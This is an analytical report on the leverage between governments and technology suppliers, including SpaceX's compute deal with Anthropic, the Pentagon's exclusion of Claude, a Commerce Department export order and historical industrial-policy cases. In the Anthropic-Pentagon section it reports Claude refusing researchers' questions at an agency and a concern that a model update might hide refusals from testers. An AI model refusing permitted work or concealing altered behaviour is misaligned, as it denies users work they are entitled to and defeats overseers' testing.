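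Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. If Google's payments began only in October and the rest of SpaceX's revenue stayed the same, Anthropic would account for about 43 percent of the total and Google for another 13 percent. SpaceX, which makes Grok, would then get more than half of its revenue from two of Grok's competitors.

Much of this money is not guaranteed, because Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that run to January and March 2027. If it gave notice at the end of March, it would owe at most about seven months of payments from December onwards, or $22 billion of the $120.5 billion.

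Losing its main data-centre tenant would hurt SpaceX. The company made $19.6 billion of capital investments in the third quarter, and most of its capital spending in the previous quarter went on AI computing. Gerut cites analysts who expect its debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. SpaceX would have to find another tenant or use the data centres itself while it continued to pay its lenders.

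Anthropic depends on SpaceX as well, because it would have to replace a lot of computing power quickly if the arrangement ended. It has other suppliers, including Nscale and Lambda, according to Dir.bg's *Anthropic измести правителството на САЩ като най-голям клиент на SpaceX* (2026). While chips are scarce, SpaceX can find a new customer more easily than Anthropic can find a new data centre, but a surplus of chips would put Anthropic in the stronger position.

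The original terms let SpaceX cancel too. If the new terms do too, Musk could give a competitor three months to move. But SpaceX would lose $9.3 billion of revenue a quarter, over three times its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Cutting off the competitor would cost SpaceX far more than cutting off one small manufacturer would cost an AI supplier.

### How much of the leverage comes from AI

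Little of SpaceX's leverage comes from its AI models. Grok ranked fifth among seven major assistants by web visits in May 2026, so a user who lost access could switch to any of several more popular ones. SpaceX's data centres give it more leverage, but Oracle and CoreWeave rent out the same kind of chips.

Customers have far fewer alternatives to SpaceX's satellites and rockets. Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would "collapse immediately" without Starlink. Novelly (2026) writes in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* that the US government has no replacement for SpaceX in critical military and space missions. All the episodes in which someone limited or refused a service involved satellites, and none required advanced AI. SpaceX is therefore good evidence that one person can gain leverage over governments by owning infrastructure, but weak evidence that AI produces such leverage.

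AI revenue affects the balance of power between SpaceX and the US government. Dir.bg reports that US government agencies were probably the customer that supplied 16.6 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, down from about 20 percent a year earlier. Since total revenue grew by 161 percent, those shares imply that government payments more than doubled, from about $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion. SpaceX therefore depends less on the government, even though the government is buying more. In November Musk offered to cancel any contract that the government didn't want. He can make that offer more comfortably when most of SpaceX's revenue comes from AI developers, though he would lose this advantage if they left.

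### A position earned through lower costs

SpaceX's defenders can point out that customers chose it because it was cheaper and more reliable. Granda (2026), in *SpaceX Initiation Report*, credits it with turning launch from a scarce, custom-made service into an industrial operation through frequent flights and reusable rockets. A booster that costs $40 million to build and flies ten times adds $4 million plus refurbishment to the cost of each flight, rather than the full $40 million it would add if it flew only once.

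SpaceX seems to have passed part of the saving on to buyers, since the Space Force has paid much less per mission on average to SpaceX than to United Launch Alliance. NASA helped SpaceX early on, but it also helped other companies that achieved less. SpaceX also supplied Ukraine within days, when no other company had a comparable satellite network ready.

This is a good argument against punishing SpaceX for its size, and it suggests that breaking up the company could make launches more expensive, but it does little to justify leaving SpaceX's control of essential services unchecked. A ministry that gets a good price still needs to know who can disconnect its drones. Low prices also help explain the dependence, because each buyer had good reason to choose SpaceX, and together they left the government with one main supplier. Clayton Swope, a space specialist at a Washington think tank, told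 Novelly that reliance on one vendor had long made people in the Pentagon uncomfortable.

SpaceX's competitors are behind. Dave Cavossa, the head of an industry association, expects Amazon's satellite network, Leo, to become operational in a year or two. The European Union's planned constellation, IRIS², should follow in the 2030s, according to Libertatea's *Uniunea Europeană caută alternative la Starlink pentru Ucraina*. Taiwan has committed $1.3 billion to its own satellites, and Canada is relying on the domestic operator Telesat. The Pentagon has offered Rocket Lab, a launch competitor, a conditional loan of $150 million. SpaceX's plan to retire the Falcon 9 has reportedly left the Space Force short of options for future launches.

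As with gallium, each dispute gives customers another reason to pay for a substitute. The Canadian province of Ontario cancelled a $100 million Starlink contract after the United States imposed tariffs, and Italy's talks on a $1.63 billion military deal stalled. Together, the two deals were worth about a third of what SpaceX's connectivity business earns in a quarter, so these setbacks probably did little to restrain the company. Both customers were also reacting to American policy, which Musk influences but does not control.

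### What Congress is planning

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and have promised to investigate Musk's companies starting in January. Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Musk to ask what changed in Starshield in October, why, and whether SpaceX acted alone or on an official's orders. He also wrote to the director of national intelligence that the committee can't approve money for government systems that the government doesn't fully control. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026) quotes from both letters.

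Both Republicans and Democrats have raised the concern. On 16 October, nine senators, four of them Republicans, asked for an investigation. The Pentagon's inspector general declined a bipartisan request later that month. In November, the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen and the Republican Thom Tillis demanded that SpaceX and the Pentagon preserve their records and hand over the contracts.

Congress's most obvious threat is to withhold funding, but 444.hu's *Elzárhatják a demokraták a SpaceX pénzcsapját, ha Musk nem magyarázza meg* (2026) notes that cutting SpaceX's money could endanger systems that the United States can't replace. Trump has promised to protect Musk and could veto legislation aimed at him. Some commentators want to nationalise the company, but Congress also has narrower options.

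The most practical option may be to change the terms of new contracts. Congress could require that only government staff be able to alter the speed or coverage of a military service, and that the system record every change somewhere SpaceX can't erase it. This would not require ending purchases from SpaceX. With such a record, Himes would also have had answers to his questions about October.

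## When governments and AI firms overrule each other

The US government struggled even to find out who had limited Starshield, and it had no substitute for the service. Anthropic had far less leverage in 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for two purposes. The Pentagon stopped buying from the company and tried to make every military contractor do the same. Three months later, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models worldwide.

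### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

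Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns understandable but said that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to the military, or treat Claude as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence.

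Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave those that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Under that rule, an engine-parts maker with one Pentagon contract would have had to stop using Claude in its civilian factory too.

On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic from Pentagon systems under two supply-chain laws. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, and described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security. The day after the exclusion, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

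### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders can't plan around a supplier's moral objections. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told negotiators that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Unlike elected officials, who answer to voters for how they use force, Amodei answers to Anthropic's board and shareholders. If each supplier added its own rules, the military's options would depend on whose software it had bought.

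Part of Anthropic's case was that it had tested Claude and didn't believe the model was reliable enough to choose whom to kill. It also argued that some uses of AI are lawful only because the law is out of date. For example, an agency may be allowed to collect scattered records about millions of people because nobody could have read all the records when the rules were written, but an agency with AI could read them. If a company declines to supply a tool for this, the government can still seek one elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

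The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy a different model, but it doesn't justify banning contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. Anthropic's argument justifies withholding its own product, but withholding it can't protect Americans from surveillance if a competitor sells the Pentagon a model without the restriction. Only legislation could set a limit for every supplier.

Anthropic also had much less control over its product than SpaceX has over its satellites. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, change a model after delivery or shut it down. The two restrictions were contractual promises that the company had no technical means to enforce. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim and argued that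 the company might secretly alter a future version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. These tests would catch an obvious refusal but might miss a well-hidden one.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her remark that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command.

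Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252, the law at issue, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found no sign that Anthropic was an adversary, and concluded that the government had violated its right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the Pentagon in public. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

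In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one on 25 September. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks a form of manipulation. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that they were irrelevant under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

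The different wording of the two laws explains most of the difference between the rulings, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court found that it had excluded the company because of the contract dispute. The appeals court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This appears to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin had treated as minor because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

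Together, the rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, and other agencies may buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, based on only three major cases since 2018 in which that court reversed rulings for the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

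### How hard Claude was to replace

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with Google, xAI and six other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems. In June, Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, MeriTalk reports. The deadline for the move was 180 days from early March.

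Claude was therefore replaceable within months, though not quickly enough for a crisis. These figures come from officials who had reason to make the change sound easy, and they don't show whether the new models did the work as well. Some agencies also still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, news reports cited in Lin's ruling said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using its Mythos model.

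Anthropic could replace the Pentagon as a customer much more easily. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That was about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion in annual revenue that the company was on course to earn in February, and about 0.2 percent of the more than $47 billion it was on course to earn by May. Hegseth's order to contractors was a greater danger. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures, and the company told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stayed in force. Lin suspended them after a month, so nobody knows how accurate that estimate was.

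A company that earned most of its revenue from the Pentagon could hardly have refused. Anthropic may even have gained customers from the dispute, since Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after the ban. Harris and Cho also report that some users deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made its deal.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

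The government was apparently worried that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards and could use the model to discover and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge who was right about the danger.

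The order's legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its trained parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three advisory opinions it had issued since 2009 indicated otherwise. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it.

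On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order. One customer with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn it. Anthropic disputed the order but complied at once, whereas it had resisted the Pentagon for months. Anthropic could find other customers for Claude, but only the US government could give it permission to export.

### Companies that agreed

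While Anthropic's models were restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

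Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. The company had worked with the administration on the release since before the order to Anthropic, which supports that description. But by the time it agreed, it had seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objects to this kind of process becoming the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

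In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD accepted a more unusual condition for export licences. They agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law forbids charging for licence applications. Neither company sued, since they were better off paying for a licence than having none.

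In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. The following month the government gave the charge a firmer legal basis by imposing a 25 percent import tariff on such chips, which it could collect when they passed through the United States on their way to China. Beijing could still limit Washington's leverage by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chips, as it had done with the earlier model.

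The commitments signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 are not legally binding. A company can't be fined or lose a licence simply for breaking them, and keeping them gives it no right to fair treatment. Companies that remember the June order may still feel pressure to comply. That pressure would come from powers the government holds under other laws, and the commitments don't limit how it uses those powers.

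### Customers in other countries

A supplier's home government can affect customers abroad even when it targets neither the supplier nor the customer. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Americans who provided him services risked fines and prison. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

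Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. This statement is compatible with Khan losing his email, but it doesn't establish whether Microsoft or the court closed his account. Either way, American law had affected one of the court's officials through the software the court used. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government.

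A second case involved Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. In July 2025, days after the European Union sanctioned the company, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had ordered this. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cut-off. A refinery can run without email for a week, but it might have to shut down if it lost an AI system that controlled its equipment.

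The June order was a broader warning to countries that import industrial AI. It applied to every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, and customers got no notice. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) cites an expert who expected the effects to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. The practical damage was probably small, because Anthropic's older models stayed available and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too little time for any factory to rebuild its production around it.

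A similar order two years after a model's release could do much more harm. The parts maker in the earlier example loses more than $4 million for each week its plant is idle. If its machines depended on the banned model and no older model could replace it, an 18-day cut-off would cost the company over $10 million, more than twice its annual fee for the AI.

Such a manufacturer would gain little from contracting with a second American developer, because one order from Washington could stop both from supplying it. Adding a Chinese supplier instead would spread the risk across two governments, but the manufacturer would then depend on both. A contract that promises uninterrupted service wouldn't help much either, because courts rarely make a supplier break its own country's law.

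The Pentagon was better protected from its AI supplier than most foreign factories are, because it ran a fixed copy of Claude that Anthropic couldn't reach. A foreign manufacturer could try to negotiate the same arrangement, but the developer of a closed model may be unwilling to send its most valuable asset, the model itself, abroad, and export controls might forbid it. Manufacturers can run an open-weight model without such an agreement, though this gives an importing country time to adapt rather than full independence.

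### Who could replace whom

| Case | Could the firm's customer or government do without it? | Could the firm do without them? | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | Yes, after some months | Yes, the contract was under 1% of revenue | Two supply-chain laws | Pentagon may exclude Claude; a court struck down the wider ban |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, it was acting as regulator | No | Export controls, newly interpreted | Anthropic complied the same day; order withdrawn after 18 days |
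| GPT-5.6 | Yes, it was acting as regulator | No | None, only a request | OpenAI limited the release |
| Nvidia and AMD | Yes, it could refuse the licences | No, if they wanted to sell these chips to China | Export licences, with a doubtful fee | Both agreed to pay |
| Microsoft and the criminal court | Email in a short time, office software over months | Yes, the court is a small customer | US sanctions | Prosecutor lost his account; court planned to leave |

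An AI company with enough other customers can defy a government that is only a customer. In the table, no company defied its home government when that government was acting as a regulator. OpenAI and the chipmakers gave way despite their large businesses and scarce products, because a regulator can refuse a company without first finding another supplier.

The Pentagon case is also weak evidence that market power protects AI companies. Anthropic's large revenue let it survive the loss of a contract, but a judge stopped the wider ban. A company with the same revenue in a country without independent courts might have had to accept its government's terms. However, the table would miss any case where a government quietly backed down because it needed its supplier.

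An AI developer could gain leverage like SpaceX's if agencies rebuilt their work around one model that ran only in the developer's data centres. The Pentagon avoided this partly because it kept fixed copies of models and partly because several developers had models of similar quality.

### The danger of a stronger executive

The same cases support the opposite worry, that state control over private AI concentrates power in the president and a few officials. Within four months of the February ultimatum, the administration had threatened to force Anthropic to supply its product, banned the company from military work, and restricted its newest models under an interpretation of export law that no earlier government had used. Congress had not passed a law on when the government may block an AI model.

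The appeals court's reading of the 2018 law could affect many companies besides Anthropic. The National Law Review article points out that almost any software supplier can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, or send an update that changes how a product works. Officials could call either ability a supply-chain risk. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic complains of "virtually unchecked power", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, similarly warned that the government could designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike.

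Officials could also use their control over access to reward friends. The government approved the 20 or so companies that received GPT-5.6 first. A turbine maker that got a much better model a few weeks before its competitors would gain only a small advantage, but if officials could extend that head start to a year, companies would have a strong reason to please them. Government shareholdings in AI companies could add to that influence. No published account suggests that the administration chose GPT-5.6's first users for political reasons, and cybersecurity was a plausible reason to start with a small group.

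Both uses that Anthropic refused to allow raise the fear that AI could help leaders rule without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A model without restrictions could replace surveillance analysts who might object or talk to the press. Allowing "all lawful uses" is a weak safeguard when the executive branch first decides what is lawful, often in secret. But a company's refusal is a fragile substitute for people who might refuse, because it lasts only until the company changes its mind or the government finds another supplier, as it did within hours in this case.

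Courts only partly restrained the executive. Lin blocked the wider ban within a month, but in April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion during a military conflict. The court weighed what it saw as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the military's need to manage its own AI supply, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Commerce Department's order ended before any court ruled on its legality, so a future administration could try the same thing.

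Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Mayer Brown suggests making export controls more predictable by having the department publish the capabilities that concern it, so that every developer faces the same test. Congress could add a deadline for the government to present its evidence and a right to a quick appeal. It could also decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. A law on those uses would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, and neither Amodei nor Hegseth could change it alone.

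## What earlier monopolies and industrial policies show

In March 1917, two weeks before the United States entered the First World War, the country had few military aircraft, and its two leading manufacturers were in a patent dispute. Wright-Martin owned the Wright brothers' broad patents on controlling an aircraft in flight, and Curtiss owned patents on later improvements. Any other company that built aircraft risked being sued.

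### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

A government advisory committee proposed that the manufacturers pool their patents and license them together. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, a history of the Wright brothers' disputes, recounts that Wright-Martin wanted a 5 percent royalty and the committee offered 1.25 percent. The committee promised large orders to companies that joined and threatened to take the patents for public use if they refused. Both companies agreed in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars.

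The pool soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, and saved the government from negotiating over each one or fighting long court cases. US manufacturers built 83 aircraft in 1916 and 11,950 in 1918. Most of that increase probably came from wartime orders, which would have raised production under almost any patent rules, so the figures can't show how much the pool added.

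Critics immediately attacked the pool as an "Air Trust", a cartel of aircraft makers. The government and a few manufacturers had arranged it as an emergency measure, but it lasted until the Justice Department negotiated its end in 1975, more than half a century after the emergency was over.

The government succeeded partly because it was the aircraft industry's main customer. The aircraft makers only had to accept a lower royalty, and the new orders more than made up for it. The Pentagon used a similar mix of contracts and threats against Anthropic in 2026, but it was a minor customer and demanded that the company give up a principle.

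### Bell's free patents

The Bell System ran most of the US telephone network and bought its equipment from its own manufacturing arm. In 1949 the US government sued, alleging that this shut other equipment makers out of the market. A 1956 settlement, known as a consent decree, left the company intact but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

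In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues measured how other inventors used this access. They matched each Bell patent with similar patents from other companies and compared how many later inventions built on each group. The 2017 draft found that the decree raised this follow-on innovation by 17 percent. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

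The increase lasted, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that Bell kept buying telephone equipment from itself, so a newcomer with a free licence to make that equipment still couldn't sell it to Bell. Newcomers in other industries had other customers, and most didn't have to compete with Bell because the decree barred it from most other businesses. The study can't fully separate the effect of the free licences from the effect of that ban. It also measures inventions, which may never become products or lower prices.

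Competition in telephone equipment came much later. Regulators began letting customers connect other companies' devices to the network in 1968, and a second antitrust case broke up Bell in 1984. If an AI developer owned most of the factories in an industry, forcing it to share its technology might likewise do little for competition in that industry, while helping companies in other industries.

A similar decree would also give competitors less in AI. A patent describes an invention publicly, so Bell's competitors needed only permission to use it. A closed AI model's trained parameters are secret, and a licence to use the model would be nearly useless without them. Bell's patents could stay valuable for up to 17 years, whereas competitors have usually matched a leading AI model in about a year.

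### Railways and the duty to serve everyone

Competitors could copy Bell's inventions once they had a licence, but few could afford to build a second railway to the same town. Hackler (2014) notes in the NASA history *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* that the first US transcontinental line, completed in 1869, also depended on public support through government bonds and land grants.

Some railways charged more for a short trip from a town served by only one line than for a longer trip over the same track between cities served by several lines. They also gave secret rebates to large customers. Standard Oil used such rebates to undercut refiners who paid the full rate, so the railways' pricing helped determine who dominated another industry.

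The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to publish reasonable rates, banned secret rebates and created a commission to enforce these rules. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that the commission had no power to set rates, and Congress did not grant that power until 1906, nineteen years after passing the Act.

The 1906 law also banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Several railways owned coal mines and could favour their own coal over that of independent mines. An AI developer that owns a factory and also supplies the factory's competitors could favour its own factory in a similar way. In 1909, however, the Supreme Court decided that the ban didn't cover coal from a genuinely separate company whose shares the railway owned. A railway could therefore keep its interest in a mine by transferring the mine to such a company.

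In 1935 Congress put the railways' competitors in interstate trucking under the same commission, which also protected them from competition by limiting the entry of new companies. A 1980 law let railways set most of their own rates, and average rates, adjusted for inflation, fell considerably over the next two decades. Better technology and longer trains also contributed, so the fall can't all be attributed to deregulation. Still, it suggests that rules written for a monopoly can become costly once customers have alternatives.

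### When industrial policy raised output

In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would no longer provide direct military support to its Asian allies. South Korea feared that American troops would leave, and from 1973 to 1979 it used cheap loans and tax breaks to build up industries such as steel, shipbuilding, machinery and chemicals.

Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared these industries with others before, during and after the drive. The targeted industries expanded more and became more competitive internationally, and the gains persisted after the government cut back its support following the president's assassination in 1979. Industries that bought their products benefited too. Lane also documents the fear of a troop withdrawal, which suggests that the government chose these industries partly for defence. That makes it less likely that they grew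 faster only because the government had picked industries that were already about to boom.

The comparison has a weakness that an invented example can illustrate. Suppose targeted industries grow from 100 to 180 and the others from 100 to 130. The estimated effect is

(180 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 50.

But suppose the other industries would have reached 140 if the drive had not taken loans away from them. They then lost 10. If the targeted industries would also have reached 140 without help, they gained 40. The study is therefore good evidence that support built up the chosen industries, but weaker evidence that the country gained more than it spent. Around 1980 some of the new heavy-machinery plants ran far below capacity, and the government had to push companies into mergers.

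The American space race had narrower effects. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied NASA's spending on research by contractors. Drawing on declassified CIA documents, they used US–Soviet rivalry to isolate research money that did not depend on a place's own prospects, because NASA may have chosen companies and places that were already growing. The American Economic Association notes that the data run from 1947 to 1992, long enough to capture gains that took decades to appear.

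NASA's spending raised output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing, but its overall economic effects were modest. Workers moved to places with NASA contracts, which could have made a local boom look like national growth, but Kantor and Whalley found that too few moved to make the local and national effects differ much. Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the geopolitical benefits were real but the economic results were "far more targeted" than people assume.

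Gains spread further in South Korea, plausibly because many manufacturers use steel and chemicals, while a moon rocket has one customer. Comparing two programmes in different countries can't prove this. If this explanation is right, the benefits of industrial AI would spread much more widely when its owner sells it to many manufacturers than when the owner keeps it for a few of its own factories.

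Juhász and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and found recent studies more favourable to industrial policy than older ones. The older studies mostly compared how much support an industry got with how well it did. Governments often rescue failing industries, so support can look harmful even where it helps. The newer studies look for changes in policy that had little to do with an industry's prospects, as Lane did. The review also found that results depend heavily on context. Lane is one of its three authors, so the review isn't fully independent of his findings. Programmes that leave good records may also have been better run than most.

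All of this research concerns governments. A private owner who buys factories could fund them as patiently as South Korea funded its steelworks, but would have no reason to count other companies' gains as a success.

### NASA pays for two cargo suppliers

Governments can also use their purchases to create competitors. In 2005 NASA set aside $500 million to help private companies develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. Under its usual contracts, NASA owned the vehicles and closely supervised their design. This time the companies would own their spacecraft and sell NASA cargo delivery as a service, and NASA would set few requirements beyond the safety of the station and its crew.

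Twenty companies applied, and in August 2006 NASA chose two, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, because it wanted competition but couldn't afford to fund more companies properly. It promised each a fixed sum, paid in parts as the company completed agreed steps. A company that overspent had to cover the difference itself.

*Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned* (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013) gives the payment schedule for SpaceX's initial $278 million. NASA paid about $23 million for a management plan, $10 million for each of three rounds of fundraising, and only $5 million for each of three demonstration missions, which together made up about 5 percent of the total. SpaceX got most of the money while it was still designing and testing, which helped a young company survive but left NASA exposed to losses if the rocket failed.

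Rocketplane Kistler failed sooner because it couldn't raise enough private money. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 without paying for the steps the company hadn't reached, and replaced it with Orbital Sciences four months later. In 2001, by contrast, NASA cancelled the X-33, an experimental spaceplane it had been developing with Lockheed Martin, and had no second company building one.

SpaceX delivered its first cargo in May 2012 and Orbital in September 2013. NASA eventually paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital $288 million, and the companies and their partners covered more than half of the development costs. Hackler reports that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket cost about $400 million to develop, while estimates from NASA's cost model ranged from $443 million to about $4 billion. The saving was therefore between about 10% and 90%, depending on the estimate used.

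NASA also committed to buying flights before either company had reached the station. In December 2008 it ordered 12 from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. Lindenmoyer and colleagues, who managed the programme or worked for its suppliers, say such a commitment makes it much easier for companies to raise money. They had an interest in calling the programme a success, but it produced two working spacecraft, which is strong evidence that it succeeded.

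### Why SpaceX pulled ahead of Boeing

NASA used the same approach for astronauts in 2014, with fixed-price contracts for SpaceX and Boeing. The results were very uneven:

| | SpaceX | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Award in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Estimated price per seat in 2019 | $55 million | $90 million |
| Capsule | Updated version of its cargo capsule | New design |
| Certified to carry astronauts | 2020 | 2027 at the earliest |
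| Crewed flights by June 2026 | 12 missions | One test flight |

SpaceX had a head start because NASA had already paid it to develop and fly a cargo capsule. It had also learned to build many parts itself and to test early versions repeatedly instead of relying on detailed analysis and a single test. It still had serious setbacks, including a rocket explosion in 2016 and a failed parachute test in 2019.

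Boeing's decades of experience in spaceflight seem to have made NASA less careful. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* found that the agency was overconfident in Boeing, accepted unrealistic schedules and didn't use its limited right to see the company's flight-simulator data. With only two companies to compare, it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

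Boeing also got more money by taking advantage of NASA's wish for a second supplier. In 2016 it asked for higher prices than its contract set. Senior NASA officials believed Boeing would otherwise leave the programme, and NASA agreed to pay an extra $287.2 million for four missions in return for faster production and more flexible dates. In *NASA’s Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), NASA's Office of Inspector General judged $187 million of spending unnecessary and noted that NASA never asked SpaceX for a competing offer. This was a form of hold-up by the weaker supplier. A buyer determined to keep two suppliers can't easily threaten to drop either.

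The second supplier also affected safety. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, carried two astronauts to the station in June 2024, but its thrusters malfunctioned on the way. NASA brought the capsule home empty and, because it had two suppliers, was able to return the astronauts on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. But wanting two suppliers had also put pressure on NASA to trust Starliner. The agency acknowledged in February 2026 that this wish had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission.

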